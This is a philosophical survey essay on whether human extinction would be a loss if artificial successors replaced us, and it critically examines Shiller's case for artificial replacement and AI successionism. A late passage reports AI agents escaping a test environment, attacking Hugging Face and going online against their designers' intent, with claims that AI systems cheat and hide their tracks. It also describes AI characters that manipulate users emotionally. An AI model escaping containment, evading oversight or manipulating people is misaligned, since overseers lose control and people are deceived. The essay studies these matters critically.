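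Existing institutions and practices also protect people. According to a review in Jotwell, Graham Gee and Grégoire Webber apply Oakeshott's ideas to constitutional law and read him as wanting to protect present practices, rather than the past, because those practices contain achievements of justice that we should not lightly exchange for an uncertain future. Burke likewise feared that once a legislature could ignore long-established ownership, nobody's property would be safe. He complained that France's National Assembly showed less respect for ancient estates than Britain's Parliament showed for a tenant's right to a cabbage garden.

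Jefferson thought that holders of ancient privileges had no right to compensation for losing them, even if they had bought them, because the seller had no right to sell them forever. Neither his rule nor Burke's works in every case. Burke's would eventually protect land that the owner's ancestors took by force, and Jefferson's gives a poor family no lasting claim to the field it has farmed for generations.

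### Respect for existing value and colonised peoples

In *Placed*, Switzer (2023) argues that Cohen's conservatism should count against colonial rule. She thinks people belong to particular places, with their languages, memories and ways of living on the land, and that we should accept this belonging as given. Colonisers treated places and peoples as raw material for something supposedly better, so respect for existing value supports those who resist them. She says Cohen himself was interested in extending his view this way.

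Switzer's main example comes from the Nahua of Tlaxcala, in colonial Mexico. In 1553 the town council, made up of Nahua lords, complained that Spanish demand for cochineal, a red dye, had led people to plant cactus instead of food. Within eight or nine years maize, beans and chillies had become expensive, fields were overgrown and there was famine. The lords also said that the growers had become vain and neglected their duties, and that nobody can eat money. Switzer sees this as a community losing its connection to the place that sustained it.

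The famine supports her reading, but the complaint about vanity is weaker evidence because it came from nobles who were watching commoners earn their own money. The commoners might have described the change differently. Her other evidence doesn't have this problem. People whom the Spanish moved into new towns often went back to their ancestral homes and fields.

Switzer acknowledges that respect for tradition can seem to protect the oppression of women and minorities. She replies that some of the cultures colonisers destroyed respected women more than the order that replaced them did. She also follows Cohen in holding that moral claims take priority over everything else, so people may change an inherited identity for moral reasons, and do so quickly when waiting would cause harm. This is a good answer, but it means we can't use respect for existing value to determine which parts of a culture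 are just.

A harder problem is that the colonial order also exists now, so Cohen's principle seems to protect it, just as it protects the transformed All Souls. A settler town that has stood for two hundred years has churches, graves and people who love it. Switzer answers that the colonised peoples' past is still alive in the present. The Mohawk writer Taiaiake Alfred, for example, argues for recovering Indigenous language, land and culture. If Switzer is right, many of these cultures still exist and are under threat, so Cohen's principle applies to them directly. Where no speakers, descendants or memories survive, the principle gives no reason to restore what was there. The case for returning stolen land doesn't depend on the principle either, since theft is wrong whether or not the thief destroys anything valuable.

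The principle adds a reason why a good substitute may not be enough. Even if the reserve in Kenya had had better grazing and water than the country the Masai left, they would still have lost the hills they had named first.

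## Whether human extinction would be a loss if something took humanity's place

People who lose an institution or a homeland usually live on to miss it. If humanity died out and machines or genetically modified people took its place, no human being would be left to miss what was lost. That could make extinction the worst loss of all, or it could mean the loss ends when the last person who minds it dies.

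Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species dies out, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. This resembles the difference between dying and being dead. You can dread a painful death without minding that you will no longer exist, or you can mind both.

Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or kills them against their will. Philosophers disagree about Being Extinct, and Torres sorts their views into three groups.

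On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. A disaster that killed everyone would be the worst possible, but only because no other disaster could kill more people. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the species died out, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.

On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad as well. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third also destroys humanity's whole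 future.

Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, usually because human life contains so much suffering or because we do so much damage to the rest of nature. Most still object to killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts only what he calls a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children.

### How a successor changes each view

In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligent AI persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Suppose happy, conscious machines live on afterwards. In another version, the same machines kill everyone.

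| View | People stop having children and nothing follows | People stop having children and happy machines follow | Happy machines kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad | Very bad |
| Further loss, if only well-being matters | Very bad | No loss, if the machines are happy and numerous enough | The deaths are bad, but the machines' happiness could outweigh them |
| Further loss, if human ways of living matter | Very bad | Still very bad | Worse again |
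| Pro-extinctionist, because of suffering | An improvement | An improvement if the machines suffer less than people would have | Terrible while it lasts, then perhaps an improvement |

On an equivalence view, nothing the machines do afterwards makes the killing less bad. But a successor could affect how much people suffer as humanity dies out. We often comfort each other by saying that something isn't the end of the world. Torres points out that this comfort would not work during an extinction, so the despair might be worse than in any other disaster. People who were fond of the machines and trusted them to remember us might despair less.

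Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches an equivalence view through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In a passage that Torres quotes, she argues that if extinction did no involuntary harm to the interests of people alive now, they could not reasonably reject a principle allowing it, so it would not be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that her theory does not rule out merely possible people having a claim to exist. If they are right, extinction could wrong everyone who would otherwise have lived. But possible machines with minds like ours would seem to have the same claim, so the objection doesn't clearly favour humanity over a successor.

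The further-loss view that depends on well-being gives even less reason to oppose humanity's replacement. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and an average life of 100 years. More recent estimates, which Torres also reports, include people who exist only in computer simulations and put the possible number at 10^58 or more. Almost all the well-being in that future would belong to digital people. Someone who fears extinction mainly because it would prevent those happy lives would lose very little of what they value if our successors lived them instead.

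A pro-extinctionist wants to end suffering, so she has to worry that conscious machines might replace us and suffer on a much larger scale than we do. She might therefore prefer machines that feel nothing, although anyone who cares about future happiness would think them no better than an empty planet.

### Whether the successor counts as human

Some philosophers define humanity so broadly that replacing our species would not count as human extinction. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres observes that a superintelligent AI that killed everyone would fit this definition, so humanity would count as having survived. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use "human" somewhat more strictly, for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones.

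Two people could therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one tries to preserve our species and the other tries to replace it. An article in Salon (2023) avoids this confusion by using two terms. If genetically modified "posthumans" appeared within a generation or two and the last *Homo sapiens* then died out, that would be *terminal* extinction, because our species would be gone, but not *final* extinction, because we would have left a successor.

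There are reasons to define humanity as more than the species *Homo sapiens*. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns describes three futures in which the species survives but many people would say that humanity has ended. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, which ends art, science and complex language. In the third, everyone's life is wretched. These cases suggest that we care about what human beings can do and how well they live. But if humanity *is* those abilities and achievements, it could continue without any human beings.

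In a comment on the online post *Alignment and succession*, a reader argues that if we say what makes human beings valuable, we have to accept that something else might have more of it. If we refuse to say, we seem to be relying on the power that comes from already being here, and a stronger successor could appeal to its own power in the same way. Cohen would probably reject this choice. He could agree that humanity is valuable because of its abilities and still cherish humanity itself, as he would the old statue.

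No definition can settle whether extinction would be a loss. If machines killed everyone tomorrow, calling the machines "humanity" would not bring anybody back.

### What a successor could make good

A successor could have happiness and knowledge, and it could finish some of what we started. Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because it would leave projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe unfinished, and machines might complete that theory sooner than we would. But they could not make peace on our behalf, and in 1971 the writer I. F. Clarke included world peace and the brotherhood of man in the "unfinished business of the human race".

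Moral agency might survive too. Jonas thought human beings were the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, and he called us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". Moral agency would survive in machines that could recognise moral reasons and act on them, but not in ones that only felt pleasure.

It is less clear whether a successor could take over remembering us. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct. The key difference seems to be that others will survive them. Machines could keep perfect records of our lives, but keeping records of a person is not the same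 as missing them, as a daughter misses her father.

Nothing could make up for the particular people who died, any more than Job's later children made up for his first ones. The only exception would be if the successors *were* those people. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on proposals for artificial successors, calls extinction "benign" if our species disappears but its members live on in posthuman form. Whether that is possible depends on whether a person could survive such a change, which philosophers dispute.

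Human ways of living would also be hard to replace. Scheffler's list of what would vanish with us includes singing, dancing, jokes and warm family celebrations. A machine could look after a museum and might learn to sing, but if it never ate, aged or had parents, much of what we celebrate would mean nothing to it. If machines copied a wedding exactly, the copy would lack some of the original's value, much as Elliot argues a replanted forest does.

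The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity has noninstrumental value because of our capacities for language, reason, morality and art, and our sense of history. In passages that Finneron-Burns quotes, he says that we can cherish something with this kind of value without wanting more instances of it, and that our reason is to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state. She replies that humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx of Giza. A forest survives only if new trees grow as the old ones die, whereas we can preserve the Sphinx without building more sphinxes.

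A successor would then be a different forest on the same land. A successor with the capacities Frick lists would be enough if we only want the world to contain beings with those capacities, but not if we want humanity itself to continue.

One of Frick's own examples suggests that continuity between generations matters more than the biological species. He imagines that humans continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch and does not know that any earlier one existed. The species survives, he says, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Machines that knew our history and carried on our work might preserve more of it than those people would.

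### Why the living need someone to come after them

The prospect of Being Extinct could also harm people beforehand. According to Torres, Scheffler argues that if we knew extinction was close, many of us would become despondent and lose interest in much of what now gives our lives value. This harm would be part of Going Extinct, so even an equivalence theorist should count it.

Whether a successor would lessen the loss depends on what people are working on. A mathematician whose proof needs another century might be happy for machines to finish it. A doctor looking for a cancer vaccine would find little comfort in successors who can't get cancer, and a couple saving an heirloom for their grandchildren would find none.

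In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that exactly when humanity disappears does not matter from an abstract and impersonal point of view. But people want successors who will think about them and their work, just as they want children to whom they can leave something they value. Lenman regards this as a personal and local concern that can be a virtuous part of an ethical life.

If Lenman is right, living people can object to being the last generation without showing that humanity matters to the universe. Any later generation would have the same objection, so there might never be a good time for humanity to end. However, his argument does not rule out a successor that people would be content to leave the world to. Whether a successor is acceptable would depend largely on what people want from those who come after them, which varies from person to person.

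These arguments all concern cases where humanity could have continued. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) think that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. But if an incurable virus or climate change brought us to the brink of extinction, they think a successor that could preserve this value and hand it down might be useful. In the neutral rule, L would then be close to zero, because we would lose humanity whatever we did. Someone could therefore support creating such a successor and still think that no successor, however good, would justify *ending* humanity.

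*AI Successors Worth Creating?* objects that the effort might be better spent on avoiding extinction. If the threat came from a rogue AI, for example, a friendly AI able to protect our successors from it could presumably protect us too.

### What would make a newcomer an heir

Suppose we build conscious machines that take intense pleasure in counting raindrops. They have no interest in art, science, justice or friendship, and they let our libraries rot. Each is a separate individual, and none of them ever harms anyone. After the last human dies of old age, they go on counting happily for millions of years. It seems odd to call these machines our heirs, even though they come after us.

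Descent is an obvious candidate for what makes a successor an heir. The online post *Why I am not a successionist* compares our evolution from chimps with a history in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The chimps leave descendants only in the first history. The example doesn't show decisively that descent matters, because sterilising the chimps would be wrong whoever did it. Descent can't be enough, since we would have made the raindrop counters ourselves. It may not be necessary either, since an adopted child can be an heir in every way that matters.

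The blogger Scott Alexander considers several other conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), which begins with two stories. In the first, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, and some of them merge. The AIs then spread through the galaxy, and remember us fondly even if we die out. They still make art, though we might understand it no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*, and they still argue about politics and philosophy. In the second, a "paperclip maximiser", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, kills everyone. It has no conscious experience, makes no art, and destroys all record of us to use the atoms.

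Alexander doubts that we can guarantee the first story by merging with AI. He points out that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a human grandmaster working with a chess program could still beat the program alone, but today the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time people could merge with AI, the human part would likewise only slow things down.

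He also asks whether the successors would be conscious, and thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* supports this with a thought experiment in which you could live much longer, but would spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might write a great novel, but no one, including you, would ever consciously read it. Few of us would want those years. Similarly, a world of unconscious machines could make constant progress in science and the arts without anyone being aware of it.

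Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. There are already millions of copies of GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, but he is unsure whether a group of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. On the total view, the difference matters only if it affects the amount of happiness. But a single mind would have nobody to love or argue with, and much of what we value needs at least two people.

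He thinks successors would pick up some of our interests whatever their goals were. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, to make better paperclip machines. Successors are less likely to share our interest in music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. An AI optimised solely for one purpose might have no music and no curiosity about anything beyond that purpose.

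Alexander's last condition concerns how the successor takes over. He would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace us by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us all and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He still thinks we should stop them with a computer virus if we could, because they would be violating our basic rights to life, liberty and property.

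| Condition | Raindrop counters | Invading aliens | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Only in that we made them | No | Only in that we made it |
| Interests we would recognise | No | Probably | No |
| Consciousness | Yes | Presumably | No |
| Separate individuals | Yes | Presumably | No |
| Our consent | Possibly | No | No |

The raindrop counters clearly fail only one condition, but that one seems to matter most for being an heir. Heirs can disagree with us a great deal. Most people today reject what the ancient Romans believed about slavery, but we still read Roman poets and argue with Roman philosophers. The raindrop counters would have no interest in any of our questions. Their happiness would still be good for them, and many people would prefer a planet full of them to an empty one.

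Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, asks his guests how we should define a "worthy successor". In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the British cosmologist Martin Rees treats consciousness as the deciding condition. If that were the only condition, we should step aside for the raindrop counters. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead describes the successor as a whole civilisation that has become wiser with the help of AI. The raindrop counters would fail that test, and a civilisation that passed it might still include human beings.

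Unlike the other conditions, consent mostly concerns Going Extinct. A successor that shared our values could still have wronged us by taking our place without consent, just as a burglar who takes excellent care of your paintings has still stolen them. It would also be hard to know whether people had really consented. If the AI in Torres's scenario offered good arguments against having children, people could make up their own minds, but if it manipulated them more skillfully than anyone ever had, their agreement would mean little. Nor could a majority consent for everyone. Estimates of the smallest population that could keep the species going range from about 150 to 40,000, so a small group who refused might be enough to prevent extinction.

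### What surveys have found

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether most people share Parfit's view. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from 0 to 80 percent or the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second step as judging extinction "uniquely bad".

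Other groups saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

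| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The low figures in the first row do not show that most people hold an equivalence view. The first step kills 6.4 billion of the eight billion people alive, and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Someone could believe that extinction adds a loss as bad as four billion deaths and still say that the first step is worse. The researchers think people focused on the immediate deaths and gave less thought to the distant future. That would also explain the answers about zebras, whose individual deaths probably upset people less.

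None of these versions included a successor. In the happy-future version, the description of extinction also included the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. People may have been responding to that loss, to the happiness nobody would enjoy, or to the end of humanity itself. An experiment could separate these reasons by adding an outcome in which everyone dies but happy machines preserve our knowledge and culture.

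Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China about extinction within the next 100 years. In each of three surveys, between 66 and 70 percent said it would be bad, and fewer than 10 percent said it would be good. People tended to think extinction bad even if it involved no suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that extinction would mean losing all human progress, failing in our duty to protect future generations, and causing pain to those who died. A successor could perhaps build on our progress, but leaving the world to machines seems unlikely to protect future generations of people.

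Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announces a survey of philosophers that includes a question about what would follow if a new species of humans replaced us. People who would accept a new human species might still object to being replaced by machines.

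## The argument that artificial minds should replace humanity

Some people think we should make way for artificial minds even if nothing else threatens us. Shiller's 2017 article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should do so once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. He thinks we should then arrange for our species to die out, so that these creatures can have the resources we would have used. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

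### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish. They could fall in love, write novels and enjoy the beauty of a mathematical theorem. He admits that their capacity for consciousness is the most controversial part of this assumption, and he does not try to prove it. He argues briefly that engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do, so they can probably build something that acts just as we do. If similar internal processes produce that behavior, he says, we should think it has similar experiences, as we do with other animals.

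Shiller also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave our vices out of artificial minds. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we age, want things we can't have, give in to temptations that harm us, and treat each other cruelly. He thinks an intelligent being need not have any of these flaws, and that we need not pass them on.

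His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make the lives of later generations much better whenever we can do so at relatively little sacrifice to ourselves, even if different beings would then exist. He supports it by starting from a more widely accepted principle, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves. Most of us think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for profit, even though the people who suffered from it would owe their existence to our choice.

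Shiller doubts that anyone can accept the ban on harming future generations while rejecting the duty to benefit them. When our choices determine who will exist, we can't make any particular future person worse off. We can only bring about one group with a higher level of well-being or another group with a lower one. A rule against choosing the lower level then seems to be the same as a rule in favour of the higher one, even though making lives worse might seem wrong in a way that failing to improve them is not. He adds that most policies with large effects on the future do both good and harm, so we could hardly do anything if the good never counted.

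That last point isn't enough to support his conclusion. The joys in a child's life can make up for its pains, so that it isn't wrong to have the child, but many people deny that those joys give anyone a reason to have children. Likewise, a policy's benefits might make up for its harms without giving us a reason to look for benefits to provide. The argument about higher and lower levels is better, at least when the number of future beings is the same either way.

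The final premise is that resources are finite. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 units of resources, that a human life uses 10 units and contains 80 units of well-being, and that an artificial life uses 5 and contains 120. The resources can then support either ten humans, with a total well-being of 800, or twenty artificial creatures, with a total of 2,400.

Shiller compares this with a choice parents face. According to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. If an artificial child would have the best life, Shiller thinks it makes no difference that the child is made of silicon. But he prefers his own principle, because it counts every later generation as well as the next one.

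### Extinction without killing anyone

Under Shiller's proposal, people could have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He does not want anyone to force this change on people who oppose it, or to commit suicide for it. Because people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, he leaves open whether we have an obligation to replace ourselves. He says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

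These limits protect his argument from the usual objection to replacing persons. If someone kills a forty-year-old woman to make room for a happier person, she loses forty good years that she wanted to live. In Shiller's scenario, everyone lives out their life, and artificial minds are created in place of human children, who lose nothing by never being born.

Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice required of us is small, so his argument requires that the last human beings live in reasonable comfort. He thinks they could, because they would have the company of their artificial progeny as well as each other. That company might console someone who fears loneliness, but it would do much less for someone who wants grandchildren.

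Extinction is also unlikely on his view, because he respects people's choices and some people will go on having natural children. His thesis is therefore about what we should do if nearly everyone comes to agree with it.

### Three objections Shiller answers

One objection is that our imperfections make our lives better, perhaps because something is worth achieving only if we could have failed. Shiller grants this, but replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits were good for them, including death or bad luck in love. It would be surprising if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. We don't reason this way in the rest of life, since nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will value financial stability more later. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, anyone who thinks our present intelligence is ideal must likewise explain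 why we would happen to have the right amount.

Another objection is that we could perfect human beings instead. Shiller replies that our bodies weren't built to be easy to repair, so it will probably be easier to design a good life from scratch than to remove the flaws from ours. Even perfected humans would need food and space. In the example, ten humans whose lives were as good as the artificial ones would have a total of 1,200, half the artificial creatures' 2,400. To match that total, each human life would have to contain 240.

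The remaining objection is that human beings add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller agrees that it would be bad to fill the Earth with identical happy creatures, but he thinks artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than humans do. He adds, for readers who value natural diversity in particular, that humanity has damaged it enormously, and that an artificial population could use part of the Earth and leave the rest to nature. This fits awkwardly with a footnote in which he calls it about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

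He also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to increase diversity. But on his own account of future people, a human child with a life worth living could not complain that creating her was unfair, because otherwise she would never have existed.

In his final reply, he concedes that if preserving a species is valuable, we could keep a token number of human beings in small communities and devote nearly everything else to artificial creatures.

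### Extinction or sharing

The concession matters more than Shiller suggests, because keeping some humans alive is inconsistent with the thesis that humanity should go extinct. We can use the example to work out what we would have to give up to keep them alive.

| Humans | Artificial creatures | Total well-being | Loss compared with no humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2,400 | – |
| 1 | 18 | 2,240 | 160 (6.7%) |
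| 2 | 16 | 2,080 | 320 (13.3%) |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 800 (33.3%) |
| 10 | 0 | 800 | 1,600 (66.7%) |

Keeping one human lowers the total by less than 7 percent, even though that human uses a tenth of all the resources. A real token population would use far less. The highest estimate of how many people it takes to keep the species going is 40,000, or 1 in every 200,000 of the 8 billion alive today. Setting aside that share of our resources for humans could not lower the total by more than the same fraction, however wonderful the artificial lives were.

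Shiller's principle is that we should act when we can *greatly* improve the well-being of future generations. Replacing nine of the ten humans raises the total from 800 to 2,240, which is a great improvement. Replacing the last one adds only another 7 percent, and with realistic numbers the gain would be too small to notice. So his principle may support a much smaller human population, but it gives almost no reason to take the final step to extinction.

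Someone who only wants to maximise total well-being would still object to each additional human, because each one reduces the total by 160. If we also value the survival of our species at 200, we should keep one human but not two, since one is enough for the species to survive. This is how Shiller concludes that we should keep only a token number of humans. But forty thousand people could not keep thousands of languages alive or fill the world's concert halls. Anyone who values human ways of living, and not just the existence of *Homo sapiens*, has a reason to keep many more.

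The case for reducing our numbers also depends heavily on the total view. Replacing everyone gains 1,600, but only 400 of that comes from better lives, because ten artificial creatures would have a total of 1,200. The other 1,200 comes from adding ten more lives. If we don't think it is important to create extra happy beings, we could stop at ten artificial creatures, which would use only 50 units and leave enough for five humans.

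A reader of *Why I am not a successionist* proposes giving everything within a billion light years of Earth to people who want ordinary human lives, and the rest to people who want to fill the universe with the best possible minds. Another reader thinks we can reach only about ten billion light years. If so, the human share is about a thousandth of the volume, and the second group gives up at most 0.1 percent of what it wants.

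This seems like a good deal for both sides, but it would not satisfy everyone. One critic replies that people alive today would be risking everything they care about to give others a small chance of utopia. Another points out that some disagreements are about what happens anywhere in the universe. Someone who opposes factory farming still objects to it even if there are vegans in another part of the universe. Similarly, someone who thinks natural human lives contain needless suffering may object to them however little space they take up.

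### Whether the machines would be conscious

All these totals assume that artificial creatures have lives that can go well. People in the industry disagree about how much machine minds resemble ours. The Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026) reports on a panel with Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, and Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft. Kernion said that the human mind does not differ in kind from a monkey's or a reptile's, and that he had always liked the idea that the mind is like a computer. Archer thinks human reason is distinctive. He said that we find ourselves thrown into a world that was already there, and that this gives us an ability to adapt that the most advanced language models still lack.

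Neither opinion is evidence about whether machines can feel. If Kernion is right, Shiller's assumption becomes more plausible. If Archer is right, today's models lack something important, but a being could be bad at adapting and still feel pain.

Some philosophers already attribute mental states to language models. According to *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current ones, have beliefs, desires and intentions. If well-being is measured by satisfied desires, this might be enough for a system's life to go well. But Shiller wants creatures that experience "exquisite joy", and having desires does not guarantee that.

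We can't find out whether AI systems are conscious by asking them, because a system that feels nothing could still claim or deny consciousness. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that developers often instruct their models to deny being conscious. In unmoderated settings, however, the AI characters that spread tend to be ones that claim consciousness, because the claim makes people want to protect them.

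It is also unclear what would count as one artificial life. Kernion said language models are "born anew in every context window" (the text a model can take into account at one time). If each conversation were a separate life, the machines would be more like Singer's merely conscious animals than like persons, with nothing to connect one life to the next. Shiller could reply that future machines will have better memories, and Kernion said AI would need a longer memory to outmatch us.

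Suppose we think the artificial creatures are conscious with probability p. If they aren't, they have no well-being. Replacing everyone then gives an expected total of 2,400p, which is more than 800 whenever p is above one-third. If p were 50 percent, someone who maximises expected well-being would replace all ten humans, despite an even chance that nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Most people would find that reckless. Keeping one human would lower the expected total only from 1,200 to 1,160, and would ensure that at least one conscious being remained.

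If we could find out by waiting whether we had created an artificial mind, we would have a further reason not to do anything irreversible. But Shiller says it is very reasonable to think we could never know, in which case waiting would not help. He warns sceptics against relying too much on this objection, because a better understanding of minds could remove it without settling the moral question.

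### Whether designers can leave out the vices

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents broke out of the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk brings up the incident and adds that AI systems often cheat, behave in ways their creators did not intend, and cover their tracks.

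His guest Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, answers that the danger of AI wiping out humanity is made up and comes mainly from science fiction. He puts it on a par with the danger of hostile aliens landing tomorrow. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that developers can choose what their models are like. A model could have a character that nobody intended and still not threaten our survival.

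According to Mounk, the agents' designers wanted them to solve some problems without internet access, but the agents got online and searched for the solutions.

Shiller assumes it will be *comparatively easy* to keep bad traits out of artificial minds, but the designers of the agents in this incident could not even rely on them to stay inside a test. The incident doesn't show that AI systems are cruel or selfish, because a program can break the rules of a test without feeling anything. It also can't refute Shiller's assumption, which is about future AI. He guessed that we would have AI equal to human beings by the end of the century.

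His reason for this assumption also looks weaker now than in 2017. He thought artificial minds could avoid our vices because they would not share our evolutionary history. But today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of our vices. Mounk mentions the worry that they may take ideas from stories about machines taking over the world. Kulveit also describes something like natural selection among AI characters. Outside their developers' control, the characters that last are those that get resources from people, for example by forming emotional bonds with them.

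A successor would also have to be good, not just seem good. Kulveit notes that some characters running on ChatGPT 4o, an older OpenAI model, have already persuaded people to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, though they don't necessarily understand ethics any better than we do. More capable systems will presumably be more persuasive. So if a machine someday seems wiser and kinder than any human, our admiration will be weak evidence that it deserves to replace us.

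### How the idea spread

Shiller's conclusion is a form of AI successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial minds to take humanity's place. Several engineers and computer scientists have come to similar views by thinking of machines as our children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that future machines alarm him less than they alarm many others, because he regards them as "mind children built in our image and likeness". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who studies how machines learn by trial and error, says that we guide and teach our children but don't treat them as machines to control, and that AI will be no different.

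Comparing machines to our children supports less than Moravec and Sutton want. Parents can decide not to leave their house to a child who turns out to be dangerous, even if they raised her well, and they can divide an inheritance among several children. Even if machines are our children, we also have human children, and nobody has explained why the machines should inherit everything.

The idea reached a wider public through a quarrel between Larry Page, then the head of Google, and Elon Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the quarrel, which took place at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning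 someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

Fortune (2026) reports that Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to this insult when he testified in his lawsuit against the company in April 2026. In his own, harsher version, reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he recalls asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answering that it would be fine as long as AI survived. Only Musk has given this account under oath, and he was suing a company whose existence he blamed on the quarrel. The date is also uncertain, because Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at his 2013 birthday party.

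Whatever Page said, calling someone a "speciesist" doesn't show that machines should replace us. Singer popularized the word as a term for people who ignore an animal's suffering because the animal belongs to another species. Someone who wants to avoid that mistake should care about a conscious machine's suffering as much as a human's. But that wouldn't entitle the machine to take our place, just as strangers aren't entitled to your home because you care about them equally. Page's idea of a competition doesn't justify replacement either, because a machine could win a contest for resources by being ruthless or very good at mining.

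In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a bigger one) or find a way to merge with the machines. He has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

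A merger would still replace humanity if it turned every human into a member of a new species. The Nation argues that moving our minds into computers would do this, because uploaded people would never age and could share memories with one another, making them so different from us that we would count them as a new species. Uploading would, however, greatly weaken Shiller's point that human bodies use too many resources, since uploaded people would no longer need farmland.

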